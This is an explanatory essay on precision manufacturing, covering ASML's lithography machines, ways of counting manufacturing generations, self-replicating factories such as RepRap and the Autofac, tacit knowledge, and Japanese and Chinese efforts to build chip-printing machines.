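Lithography machines depend on chips made with other lithography machines. Light detectors and cameras find the alignment marks, processors steer the stages, and other chips time the laser pulses. ASML states that its machines could not print the smallest features without its control software, which runs on computers.

Software also designs the masks. Features smaller than the wavelength come out smeared, so a program predicts the smearing and adjusts the shapes on the mask until the printed result is right. A field of 26 × 33 mm contains 8.6 trillion squares 10 nanometres wide. A computer that processed a million squares per second would need about 100 days for one pass over one mask, and an advanced chip has dozens of masks, so factories use many fast processors. ASML increasingly uses machine learning to cut the computing time, and in 2025 it invested €1.3 billion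 in the French company Mistral AI, partly to explore using AI models in its products and research.

Measurements of finished wafers are also used to correct the machine. ASML's optical instruments measure how well the layers line up, and software calculates a correction for each exposure, giving the factory an error map that it can update from one wafer to the next. Electron beams find smaller defects but work slowly, so ASML's newest inspection machine uses 25 beams at once and is ten times as fast as a machine with one. A wafer can take up to six months to make, and the company claims that the new machine can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of production.

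Lithography machines depend on chips, but the dependence isn't circular, because a new machine can be built with older kinds of chips. GCA's engineers could build their 1978 machine with the chips of the 1970s, many of which were made on simpler equipment that pressed the mask against the wafer or projected the whole mask with mirrors. A machine that prints 12 nanometre features needs good position sensors and processors, but their chips can be of an earlier type with larger features. It also needs a great deal of computing, which slower chips can supply given enough of them and enough time. A builder with no chips at all would have to start with much simpler machines.

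ASML reports that nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, are still in use, and that such machines make around two-thirds of the components in a device like a new smartphone. To keep them running until at least 2035, the company has to redesign circuit boards whose parts are no longer made, recover missing documents, and work out from the hardware what earlier engineers did, because the people who knew are retiring. A manufacturer can apparently lose some of its knowledge of its own product within thirty years, even while thousands of engineers at its customers are using it.

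Other companies also hold much of the knowledge. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and for the most demanding parts it often depends on a single supplier, such as Zeiss for mirrors. A rival would need those suppliers' skills as well as ASML's drawings.

### Instruments from the chip factory

Chip-making methods have changed scientific instruments at least as much as mechanical ruling did. The best-known example is the image sensor, a silicon chip divided into millions of small cells that collect the electric charge released by light. A photographic plate registers perhaps 2% of the light that reaches it, while a good sensor registers more than 80%. For an astronomer photographing a faint galaxy, replacing the plate with a sensor helped as much as making the telescope mirror six times wider. ASML markets its XT:260, a recent machine for coarser patterns, partly for making image sensors.

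A related change improved electron microscopes. From about 2012, new sensors could record electrons directly and fast enough to make a film of each exposure. Biologists could then measure the sample's slight drift between frames and correct for it, and they began to work out the structures of proteins that had previously come out blurred.

Etching can also shape silicon into moving parts. The first atomic force microscope, in 1986, traced the surface of its sample with a chip of diamond glued to a strip of gold foil. Within a few years, laboratories could etch the arm and tip from silicon, making hundreds of nearly identical probes at a time, and the instrument spread far beyond the people who could make the diamond probes themselves. Mirror makers now use it to check roughness too fine for an interferometer. On the James Webb Space Telescope, a micromachined plate with nearly 250,000 shutters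 lets a spectrograph admit the light of about a hundred chosen galaxies and block the rest.

Lithography can also make the grating itself. A grating of a given width can separate more closely spaced wavelengths when the light has a shorter wavelength at the grooves. Infrared light has a wavelength about 3.4 times shorter inside silicon than in air, so a grating that light reaches from inside a block of silicon can separate wavelengths about 3.4 times closer together than a grating of the same width in air. A diamond tool tends to chip silicon, but etching follows the layers of the crystal and leaves smooth, flat grooves. A University of Texas group made such a grating for IGRINS, an infrared spectrograph for astronomy. The method doesn't work for visible light because silicon absorbs it.

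### The position in late 2026

ASML has tested a 1,000-watt EUV light source in San Diego. According to heise online, it doubles the number of droplets to 100,000 a second and hits each one three times. That works out to about 10 millijoules of EUV light per droplet, slightly less than the 12 of the present source, so the gain in power comes from the larger number of droplets. ASML expects machines with this source to print 330 wafers an hour by 2030, and sees no fundamental obstacle to 2,000 watts. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a longer-term projection of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. The company's spokesperson called the test a research milestone, not a commercial one, because the rest of the machine still has to withstand the extra light and move the masks faster.

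High-aperture machines have just entered production. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was shipping processors with some layers printed on these machines. Intel can also print the same layers on older EUV machines, with an equal share of working chips. The announcement is good evidence that the new machines are reliable enough for a factory, but not yet that any chip depends on their finer resolution. In October, Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported that Intel had exposed more than a million wafers on the new machines, which were available nearly 90% of the time.

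Other chipmakers are moving more slowly. TSMC intends to use high-aperture machines in volume from 2030, according to a joint announcement with ASML (2026). The two companies also want to widen masks from 6 inches to 12 so that a high-aperture machine can print a whole field without stitching. They hope to have a trial production line for the masks by 2031 and to use them for advanced chips by 2033. ASML (2026) announced on the same day that Samsung had joined the effort and plans to print memory chips with high-aperture machines. The larger masks require new glass plates, electron-beam writers, inspection machines and mask stages from several companies, all of which have to be ready together.

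ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65, along with about 130 immersion DUV machines, and planned to make 30% more of both in 2027. It was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring standard EUV output to about 110 machines a year. By October the company expected even this to fall short of demand. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reported that it was considering perhaps a dozen more, and that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Zeiss and the other suppliers were not holding it back. ASML hopes to gain time by assembling machines faster and upgrading those already in factories. It is also building new workshops in Eindhoven, but the first will not open until 2029.

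## What counts as a manufacturing generation, and how many there have been

Chipmakers call high-aperture EUV machines a new generation, although ASML designed them to share as many parts as possible with the older ones. A machinist or a historian might use the word differently. There are at least three definitions:

- a fixed gain in accuracy, such as a factor of ten
- a commercial product cycle, in which a new model replaces an old one
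- a dependency step, meaning a set of tools that nobody could have made to specification without the set before it

The number of generations since Maudslay's lathe could be 3, 6, 20 or more, depending on the definition. The third definition is the most useful for estimating how long repeating the history would take, but it is the hardest to apply.

### Counting gains in accuracy

Maudslay's production lathe of about 1800 was accurate to roughly 0.1 mm, and the mirrors in an EUV machine are accurate to roughly 0.1 nanometres, a million times better. If every generation improves accuracy by the same factor, then

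number of generations = log(first error / last error) / log(gain per generation)

This gives 6 generations for tenfold gains and 20 for twofold gains. If each generation cuts the error by only a third, there are 34. Over roughly 220 years, each tenfold gain took about 36 years on average and each twofold gain about 11. The choice of factor is arbitrary because the improvement did not come in equal jumps. NIST concluded in a report on machining precision that turning, milling and grinding had changed gradually and mostly by evolution.

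The starting point is also open to dispute. The lathe was a good industrial machine, but a generation earlier Ramsden had claimed an error equivalent to about 2.8 µm at the rim of his dividing engine. Counting from his figure leaves only 4.4 tenfold gains.

The end point is better supported. Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa (2019) state in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* that each EUV mirror must be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres, and its finer roughness must be about half that. An atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across. The error can be smaller than an atom because it is averaged over the whole surface, but polishing cannot remove less than a whole atom. A seventh tenfold gain in the accuracy of a solid part's shape therefore looks unlikely.

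A more serious problem is that these errors come from different processes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best cutting and grinding machines shape a surface to within about 100 nanometres. The maker then repeatedly polishes, measures and corrects the mirror to reach 0.1 nanometres. The tenfold definition would therefore count three generations in the making of a single mirror.

### Taniguchi's chart

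In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the accuracy machining had reached and his forecast of what it would reach in future. The chart has separate curves for normal, precision and ultraprecision machining. In the version Zhang and colleagues print, which runs to 2020, these end at about 200 nanometres, 5 nanometres and 0.3 nanometres. They compare the chart's standing in their field to that of Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. They judge Taniguchi's forecast very close to what industry had achieved by 2019, especially for ultraprecision work.

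The last curve agrees with the end point used above to within a factor of three. But the top and bottom curves differ by a factor of almost 700 in the same year, so nearly three tenfold "generations" coexist.

The curve for normal machining is harder to reconcile with what machine builders report. In 2007, Mitsui Seiki's American president told Cutting Tool Engineering that commodity machines, about three-quarters of those sold, could position a tool to within about 100 µm, and that ultraprecise machines, about 5% of sales, could achieve 12 µm. The commodity figure is 500 times coarser than the chart's 200 nanometres, and no better than Maudslay's tenth of a millimetre.

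Part of the discrepancy must come from size, because the company's figures cover a machine's whole cutting space, often a metre or more across, whereas the chart presumably describes the best result on a small part. The president was also selling the expensive kind of machine. Still, a typical factory in 2007 cannot have been anywhere near six tenfold gains ahead of Maudslay in positioning a tool. It was far ahead in speed, in the shapes it could cut and in how little skill each part required, but the chart doesn't show those gains.

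### Counting products

Machine tool builders use their own products to make the next ones. For *Exploring mother machines*, Hanson interviewed several builders about "mother machines", the accurate machine tools that make parts for other machine tools. Mazak cuts the bases of its machines on a standard model from its own catalogue. Okuma builds about 44 large double-column mills a month at one Japanese factory, and many go to other machine builders.

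If a builder replaces a machine only when it wears out, the cycle lasts roughly as long as the machine's working life. Mitsui Seiki claims 75,000 hours for its machines and suggests 20,000 for a commodity machine. At 2,200 hours of use a year, those lifetimes are about 34 and 9 years. Between 7 and 25 such lifetimes would fit into the period since 1800.

But a new machine is not necessarily more accurate than the one it replaces. The Ohio firm Coldwater Machine told Hanson that its 30-year-old jig borer, a machine for making holes in exact positions, was as accurate as its coordinate measuring machine or slightly better. Replacing the borer with this year's model might provide a better controller without improving accuracy.

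Lithography has clearer product generations, because each change of wavelength marks a new kind of machine. The industry sold at least six kinds between GCA's 1978 machine and high-aperture EUV, while the smallest feature shrank by a factor of about 170, or a little over two tenfold reductions. Even here, customers and money partly determined when each change happened. A count of products helps a factory plan its purchases, but it does not show which machines engineers had to build before they could build the next.

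### Longest chain and total work

A dependency step leaves out both the size of the gain and the date of sale. To count such steps, draw every tool as a point, with arrows leading to it from the tools needed to make it. The longest dependency chain is the path through these arrows that takes the most time. The earliest possible date for any tool follows from a simple rule:

finish date = time to make the tool + latest finish date among the things it needs

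The example below uses invented times for a ruling engine controlled by light.

| Item | Needs | Years to make | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plates | – | 1 | Year 1 |
| Lathe | – | 2 | Year 2 |
| Screw | Plates, lathe | 3 | Year 5 |
| Pure lamp | – | 10 | Year 10 |
| Interferometer | Plates, lamp | 1 | Year 11 |
| Ruling engine | Screw, interferometer | 2 | Year 13 |

A single team would need 19 years to do all the work. Several teams working at once could finish in 13, but more teams would not shorten this further, because the engine cannot be made without the interferometer, or the interferometer without the lamp. Making the screw in one year instead of three would save two years of wages, but the engine would not be finished any sooner. Halving the time for the lamp would bring the engine forward by five years.

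The serial chain therefore determines how long the work takes, while the cost depends on everything in the table. Matsuura, a Japanese machine tool builder, says one machine tool has roughly 20,000 parts. If each part took an hour, one person would need about ten years to make them all, but 200 people could do it in under three weeks.

The number of links in a chain is also a poor guide to how long it took. Two chains of three items took different times: seven years for lathe, screw and engine, and thirteen for lamp, interferometer and engine.

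Lithography machines need chips, and chips are made with lithography machines. Each new machine needs only chips of an older kind, so the dependencies form a sequence of versions rather than a loop, which would make the longest chain endless.

### One chain from flat plates to EUV

The cases in the earlier sections give a chain of seven links. A link counts as historical if someone is known to have managed without it, and as necessary if there is no known alternative.

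| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plates → screw-cutting lathe | Historical | Ramsden guided his tool along a steel bar decades before scraped plates became common |
| Screw-cutting lathe → accurate screw | Historical | Robinson cut a seven-foot screw with a chisel, a file and a cast nut |
| Accurate screw → measuring engine | Necessary until lasers | Nothing else moved a carriage by small known amounts over a long distance |
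| Measuring engine → early chips | Historical | Makers could draw a mask by hand at a large size and shrink it with a camera |
| Early chips → electronic interferometer | Necessary in practice | The instrument records and calculates the height of thousands of points |
| Electronic interferometer → EUV mirrors | Necessary | A polisher cannot correct an error that no instrument can detect |
| EUV mirrors → EUV machine | Necessary | No lens transmits light of 13.5 nanometres |

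By this count there have been seven dependency steps, of which three were necessary and a fourth was necessary until lasers arrived. Each classification is a judgement, and some are close. Robinson's screw, for example, was far too inaccurate for a measuring engine, and he might have needed a lathe to improve it. Engineers would also have needed a substitute for any step classed as "historical". A lathe still needs a straight guide, even if it doesn't come from a scraped plate.

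The third verdict shows that a precondition can stop being necessary. Someone who has a laser can now make a grating without a screw, but anyone else still needs the screw or another way to get a laser.

Nobody has drawn the full diagram for modern industry, so a longer chain may exist. One slow chain ran through the mass spectrometer and the nuclear reactor to the pure mercury lamp, but lasers soon made the lamp unnecessary. The number of links also depends on how finely they are divided. Splitting "early chips" into pure silicon, masks and etching would add two links without changing the total time.

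### Hard cases

Hand scraping is a problem for all three definitions. Workers at Mitsui Seiki scrape the sliding surfaces of some of the most accurate machine tools on sale, and Cutting Tool Engineering reports that experienced scrapers reach a flatness and straightness that machines cannot. The finest grade of scraping has 90 points of contact per square inch. Yet the method is essentially the one that mechanics used in the 1830s, so scraping belongs to the newest generation by accuracy but to one of the oldest by date of invention.

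The dependency definition handles this better than the others because it treats a generation as a whole set of tools, which can include old methods. The scrapers rely on modern measurements and temperature control. It is less clear whether scraping is a necessary part of the set. The claim that it is necessary comes from a company that sells scraped machines, and Hanson found that builders disagree. Mazak defends roller guides, while Okuma uses both kinds.

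Any count of dependency steps also needs a limit on cost and time, and the count changes with the limit. Before Coldwater bought its jig borer, the firm made the same parts on ordinary machines by cutting a little, carrying the part to the measuring machine, and cutting again. The borer at least halved the processing time. Strictly, it was not a dependency step, since the firm could already make the parts. But if the old method had taken a hundred times as long, no customer would have paid for it, and most people would say that the parts "could not" be made without the borer.

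Other cases involve steps that engineers skipped. For example, the planned lithography machines for 157 nanometre light seemed unavoidable until chipmakers put water under the existing lens.

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed an even longer sequence in 1959, but it was never started. His plan, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), was a hierarchy of machine shops, each building a smaller one. If each shop were a quarter of the size of the last, six steps would shrink it about 4,000 times. Feynman realised that errors would not shrink by themselves, so each shop would have to lap its own screws and rub its own flat surfaces together in threes. Chipmakers reached much smaller sizes without these shops, by shrinking an image through a lens and etching the result, although six generations of miniature lathes might have looked necessary in 1959.

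That is a reason to distrust the "necessary" verdicts in the table above. A link marked "necessary" may only be one that nobody has found a way around yet, and a single counterexample would show that it is historical.

### Closure and the lunar factory

How much of the diagram would someone have to rebuild to become independent of existing industry? Engineers who study self-copying machines have asked a similar question about closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a manufacturing system can make.

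In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build a copy of itself in a year (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). The group distinguished three kinds of closure: the factory has to handle all the matter it needs, generate enough energy, and control every process. It also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough.

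Designers would look for any part that the factory could not make and add a machine to make it. The new machine has parts of its own, some of which may need further machines. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and equipment to make each kind requires m new kinds on average. The total is

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m)

With m = 0.5 the list stops at 2,000 kinds, and with m = 0.9 it stops at 10,000. If m is 1 or more, it never stops. The group argued that the list must stop somewhere, because the world's industry, run by people, already makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

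Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves had estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts weigh little, but they include the products of the longest manufacturing chains in this history, so a closure of 96% is a poor guide to how many generations are missing.

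The last few percent of closure also require much more raw material. The group calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to extract every element it needed. A design with 18 elements needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product, while one with the 84 elements used by American industry needed 2,984 kg. Either could reach 90% closure with 14 kg or less per kilogram. A designer who wants full closure should therefore use few materials, but the history of Invar, Nitralloy and Zerodur suggests that precise instruments need many.

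The group offered a plausibility argument, not a proof, that the factory could make all its parts. *Appendix 5F* of the study estimates that a full check would take tens of thousands of hours of work. The argument assumes about a million parts of a thousand kinds, and picks four processes from some 300 in common use: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts, the same as the lathe of 1800, and a laser would finish the parts that needed greater accuracy. The appendix allots 7 tons to the equipment for making electronics, which was optimistic even then, and one EUV machine now weighs more than the entire seed.

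A factory that can copy itself has generations in another sense, since each copy can make further copies. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 512 after ten working years. None would be more accurate than the first. Copying increases output, but a new generation of tools requires a better design or better measurement.

### A printer that prints its own parts

RepRap is a plastic-extruding 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, invented to make as many of its own parts as possible. Sells printed a set of parts, assembled them into a working copy, and used the copy to print one of its own parts (*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, 2009). The printer made 48% of the copy's parts, excluding fasteners. Sells expected design changes to raise this to 67%, and three new tool heads for resin, a conducting metal and a flexible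 plastic to raise it to 94%. The RepRap website later put the figure at 70%.

The motors, some of the electronics, the cable and the heating element would still have to come from elsewhere. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that the designers chose printing partly because it needs little force, so the machine does without the heavy cast base of a milling machine. They rejected processes that use lasers because a printer could hardly make a laser. For everything else, they relied on cheap parts available worldwide and on people to assemble the machine. They estimated that about 4,500 RepRap machines existed after two and a half years.

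The percentages depend heavily on what is counted. Fifty printed brackets count as fifty parts and a microcontroller as one, although the brackets need only a printer and the microcontroller needs a chip factory. Jones and colleagues point out that "raw material" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean a finished circuit board, a copper-clad sheet, or some copper, glass and resin. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later study of lunar replicators, defines full closure as covering both the parts and all the tools needed to make them. By that standard, RepRap is still very far from closure.

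### A workshop made from scrap

David Gingery, an American machinist, wrote a series of books on building a metalworking shop at home. Make's *All Hail Dave Gingery* lists the tools in order: a foundry, a lathe, a shaper, a milling machine, a drill press and an indexing head, which turns work through exact angles. The order matters because the charcoal foundry supplies castings for the lathe. In *The Metal Lathe*, Gingery makes the bed from these castings using simple hand methods, then completes the lathe with common hardware and improvised equipment.

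Plough Book Sales' *Build Your Own Metal Lathe* advertises a precision of 0.001 inch (25 µm) when turning a steel bar. If this bookseller's claim is right, a hobbyist with no machine tools can work about four times more precisely than Maudslay's production lathe. Gingery reportedly built two prototypes for less than $50 each.

His six tools are successive dependency steps, but they need not differ much in accuracy, so by the tenfold definition they could all belong to one generation. They also suggest that the earliest steps in the long chain can be repeated quickly, since one person with instructions and access to a scrapyard can complete them in spare time.

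However, the builder still relies heavily on scrap and bought parts that industry has already made. The foundry materials listed in *Build Your Own Metal Working Shop Series* include a steel pail, sheet metal, fire clay, and a hair dryer or vacuum cleaner to blow the fire. Instructables' *Build Your Own (metalworking) Lathe*, a guide to a similar machine, adds a motor. The builder's only precision measuring tool is a feeler gauge, a set of thin steel strips of known thickness, which takes rolling mills and gauge blocks to make. Bought bolts also depend on earlier machines, because their threads were made even by someone else's lead screw.

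### A machine shop in a box

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) proposes the Autofac, a metal box about a metre across that contains a small lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, an oven and a two-armed robot. It would weigh about 50 kg, and an AI model in a distant data centre would run it. The Autofac would make metal parts to order, including those of another Autofac.

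He estimates that a machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in an ordinary workshop. Machines a fifth of the size should work five times as fast, and a robot that never sleeps gains another factor of four, but he doubles the time because it would be clumsy:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year

or about five weeks. This is a rough calculation for a machine that he had not built. It leaves little time for finding faults, on which the makers of ruling engines spent years.

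By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics, copper wire, abrasives and insulation. Feynman got these shares by scaling down the American economy. He estimates that the "starter pack" of non-steel supplies weighs about a kilogram, which matches the 2%. Including the lubricant and cutting fluid would bring it to about 4 kg.

One reader objected that weight is the wrong measure because most of the effort goes into the light parts. Feynman agreed that the light parts are far more valuable per kilogram. The objection seems decisive if the aim is independence, but it matters less if the aim is to make a lot of steel goods cheaply in a remote place, because a kilogram of electronics is easy to ship.

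Making the steel locally would also make the scheme much larger, because a small mass of molten steel loses heat too quickly and a steel mill therefore has a minimum size. Feynman guesses that one batch would supply 100 Autofacs, and that a mill making five batches a day could serve 15,000 of them.

| System | Share it makes itself | What it has to import |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in space, in studies before 1980 | 90–96% (estimate) | Microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments |
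| RepRap in 2009 (Sells) | 48% of parts, without fasteners | Motors, electronics, cable, heating element, plastic, assembly by people |
| Gingery's workshop | No figure | Scrap metal, motor, hardware, feeler gauge |
| Autofac (Carl Feynman's proposal) | Nearly all the metalwork, from bought steel | Steel, lubricant, electronics, wire, abrasives |

None of the four makes its own electronics. Feynman writes that the smallest system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy, but another reader replied that some industries, such as piano making, are surely unnecessary. The minimum is somewhere between a machine shop and the whole world economy, and nobody has narrowed the range further.

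### Two starting points

Someone who starts with nothing has to build some version of the whole chain. On the count above, that means three or four necessary steps and a substitute for each historical one. They also have to make the steel, glass, chemicals and electricity that every step uses. Gingery's readers can repeat the first steps in a few months or years because they don't have to make these supplies.

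A newcomer working within today's industry can buy a jig borer, a stabilised laser, a set of gauge blocks and a few thousand processors, and start at the last stage of the manufacturing chain. The newcomer then needs to count only the tools that nobody sells. Harrison started this way in 1961, when he bought a finished measuring machine for his second ruling engine.

Even a few manufacturing generations can take a long time. ASML's high-aperture machines took about two, over almost ten years. Zeiss had to build new polishing and measuring equipment before it could finish the mirrors, and ASML needed the mirrors before it could finish the machine.

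## What a latecomer with the knowledge can skip: China's lithography machines

American and Dutch export controls keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, but Chinese engineers know that such machines work, and some of them used to build them for ASML. This knowledge should let them catch up quickly if ASML spent its decades of development mainly on finding out what to do, but it will help much less if ASML spent them mainly on making mirrors and getting machines to run reliably.

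### Copying a laser

Some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they have not written down or cannot write down. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how it spreads by following physicists who were trying to copy a new laser.

A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. It used gas at atmospheric pressure, which most experts had thought impossible. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and asked their physicists where they had learned to build it.

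Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, physicists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

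Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the written instructions for the laser didn't say that the lead between the capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram shows the two joined by a line, but the length of the line doesn't represent the length of the lead. The capacitor is heavy, so a builder who had only the diagram would put it on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode. The long lead slowed the pulse of current too much for the laser to work. Physicists who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

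Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very exact. A British group had the right equations but didn't know which tolerances mattered, and found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another group filed them roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the groups would have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

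Part of this was ordinary secrecy, as among the makers of gratings. Some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also concedes that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so experienced groups can sometimes work out what nobody has told them.

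A second case took much longer. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in their sapphire crystals died away extraordinarily slowly. They measured quality factors, which are higher when vibrations decay more slowly, of up to 400 million. Until 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow exchanged week-long visits with the Russians in 1998 and still failed to reproduce the high values. After another week together in June 1999, they measured more than 100 million. Within three months, a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

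Much of what the Glasgow physicists learned can be stated briefly, though the Russians had never spelled it out. The crystal should hang on a very short thread, trial runs don't need the best vacuum, and a poor result should be believed only after days of tiny changes. Collins distinguishes knowledge that people hide or have no room to print, details that one side doesn't think to mention and the other doesn't think to ask about, things that have to be shown, habits whose importance nobody has noticed, and abilities that nobody can put into words. A good enough observer could write down all of these except the abilities. Tacit knowledge cannot explain the whole delay, since the Cold War also kept the two sides apart and Western physicists suspected that the Russians simply had better crystals. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 *Nature* editorial on the case, called the significance of tacit knowledge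 "moot".

### How Japan overtook the United States

Japan's stepper industry is an example of a latecomer catching up completely. Steppers, like GCA's 1978 machine, expose a wafer field by field. Nikon says it started work on its own stepper, the SR-1, in 1976 and finished it in 1978. It began selling steppers in 1980 and shipped the first to the United States in 1982. American companies' share of the market for chip-printing machines fell from almost 90% in the late 1970s to less than 20% ten years later. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)*, Nikon and Canon then held 70 to 80% until about 2000.

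The museum attributes much of Nikon and Canon's success to their lenses. The two companies enlarged the area a stepper could print in one exposure from 10 mm square to 15 mm square. This was 2.25 times the area, so each wafer needed fewer than half as many exposures. The museum also records that by 1987 Nikon had a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.45 and a resolution of 0.75 µm. GCA's first machine had a numerical aperture of 0.28 and a resolution of about 1.25 µm.

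Nikon already had most of the skills it needed to build its SR-1 stepper. In the 1960s it had supplied lenses for photo-repeaters, the machines that print a pattern many times over on a mask, and according to the museum it had suggested to GCA that a photo-repeater could print directly on wafers. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida*, Nikon's Yoshida recalls that the stepper took its mechanical parts and control system from the company's measuring machines. Nikon's *History* also records research on optical glass in 1918, eight German specialists who came to teach in the 1920s, and a ruling engine in the 1960s. *The Fab visualizations*, an online book, reports that Nikon's engineers bought a GCA stepper, took it apart in Tokyo and built a better one. They may well have, but this can hardly explain the SR-1, which Nikon finished in the year that GCA's machine came out.

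Nikon was about two years late with a commercial stepper, but it had been making precision optics for sixty years. The Japanese government's chip programme ordered Nikon's SR-1, and Japanese chipmakers were ready to buy the machines that followed. The case is good evidence that a company with the components and the customers can overtake a leader within a decade, but poor evidence about what a company with only the knowledge can do.

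### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Potkin reported for Reuters in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* that Chinese engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project told her that the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

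Former ASML engineers led the work by reverse-engineering the company's technology. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype fills most of a factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about as big as a school bus. According to Potkin's sources, the engineers first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, failed, and then built a much larger one to get more power. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the engineers could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes.

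The project has also tried to acquire tacit knowledge. Since 2019 China has offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, used to head light-source technology at ASML, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. In Shenzhen, about 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they reassemble a part correctly. Filming is a sensible way to capture details that nobody would think to write down, but a film of someone reassembling a mirror mount can't show how Zeiss polished the mirror.

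Potkin's sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This agrees with what Collins found among the laser builders, though people who recruit veterans at such prices are likely to describe them as essential.

### Water under the lens, made in Shanghai

Immersion DUV machines are closer to production. On 27 July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing them and planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Two days later Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has absorbed teams from two older firms, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, which began testing a prototype in 2025. Reuters relied on one anonymous source,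 who said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that a factory had begun validating them by running trial wafers and checking the results. "28nm" refers to a class of chip, not the width of a line.

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the news with a forecast made only a month before by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, that Chinese immersion machines would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The forecast could still turn out right, because five machines on trial are not commercial-scale production. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese machine able to make the more advanced 7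 nm class of chip, which takes several exposures per layer.

SMEE's older types of machine, which use no water and work at wavelengths of 365 and 248 nanometres, have a longer record. In November 2026 the company claimed, in Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, that they had run on production lines for long periods, processed more than 10 million wafers and been operational over 92% of the time. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, and the figures are SMEE's own. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour for 92% of the year processes about 1.2 million, so roughly eight machines could process 10 million in a year, which is production use but a small share of China's chip industry.

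### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded two years earlier, showed a prototype EUV light source that works by firing a laser at droplets of metal. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that the company claimed more than 15 watts of power and 90% domestic components, and that it needed another three to five years to bring the source to market.

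ASML's source produces 600 watts, forty times the 15 watts that Langdao Silex claims. If exposure speed depended only on the source, an ASML machine that prints 220 wafers an hour would print five or six with 15 watts. The real gap is probably wider. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, a summary of the Tom's Hardware article, adds that the company seems to have measured the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected it. Langdao Silex also claims that its source has run continuously for more than 100 hours, but nobody outside the company has checked this. It did not switch the source on at the exhibition.

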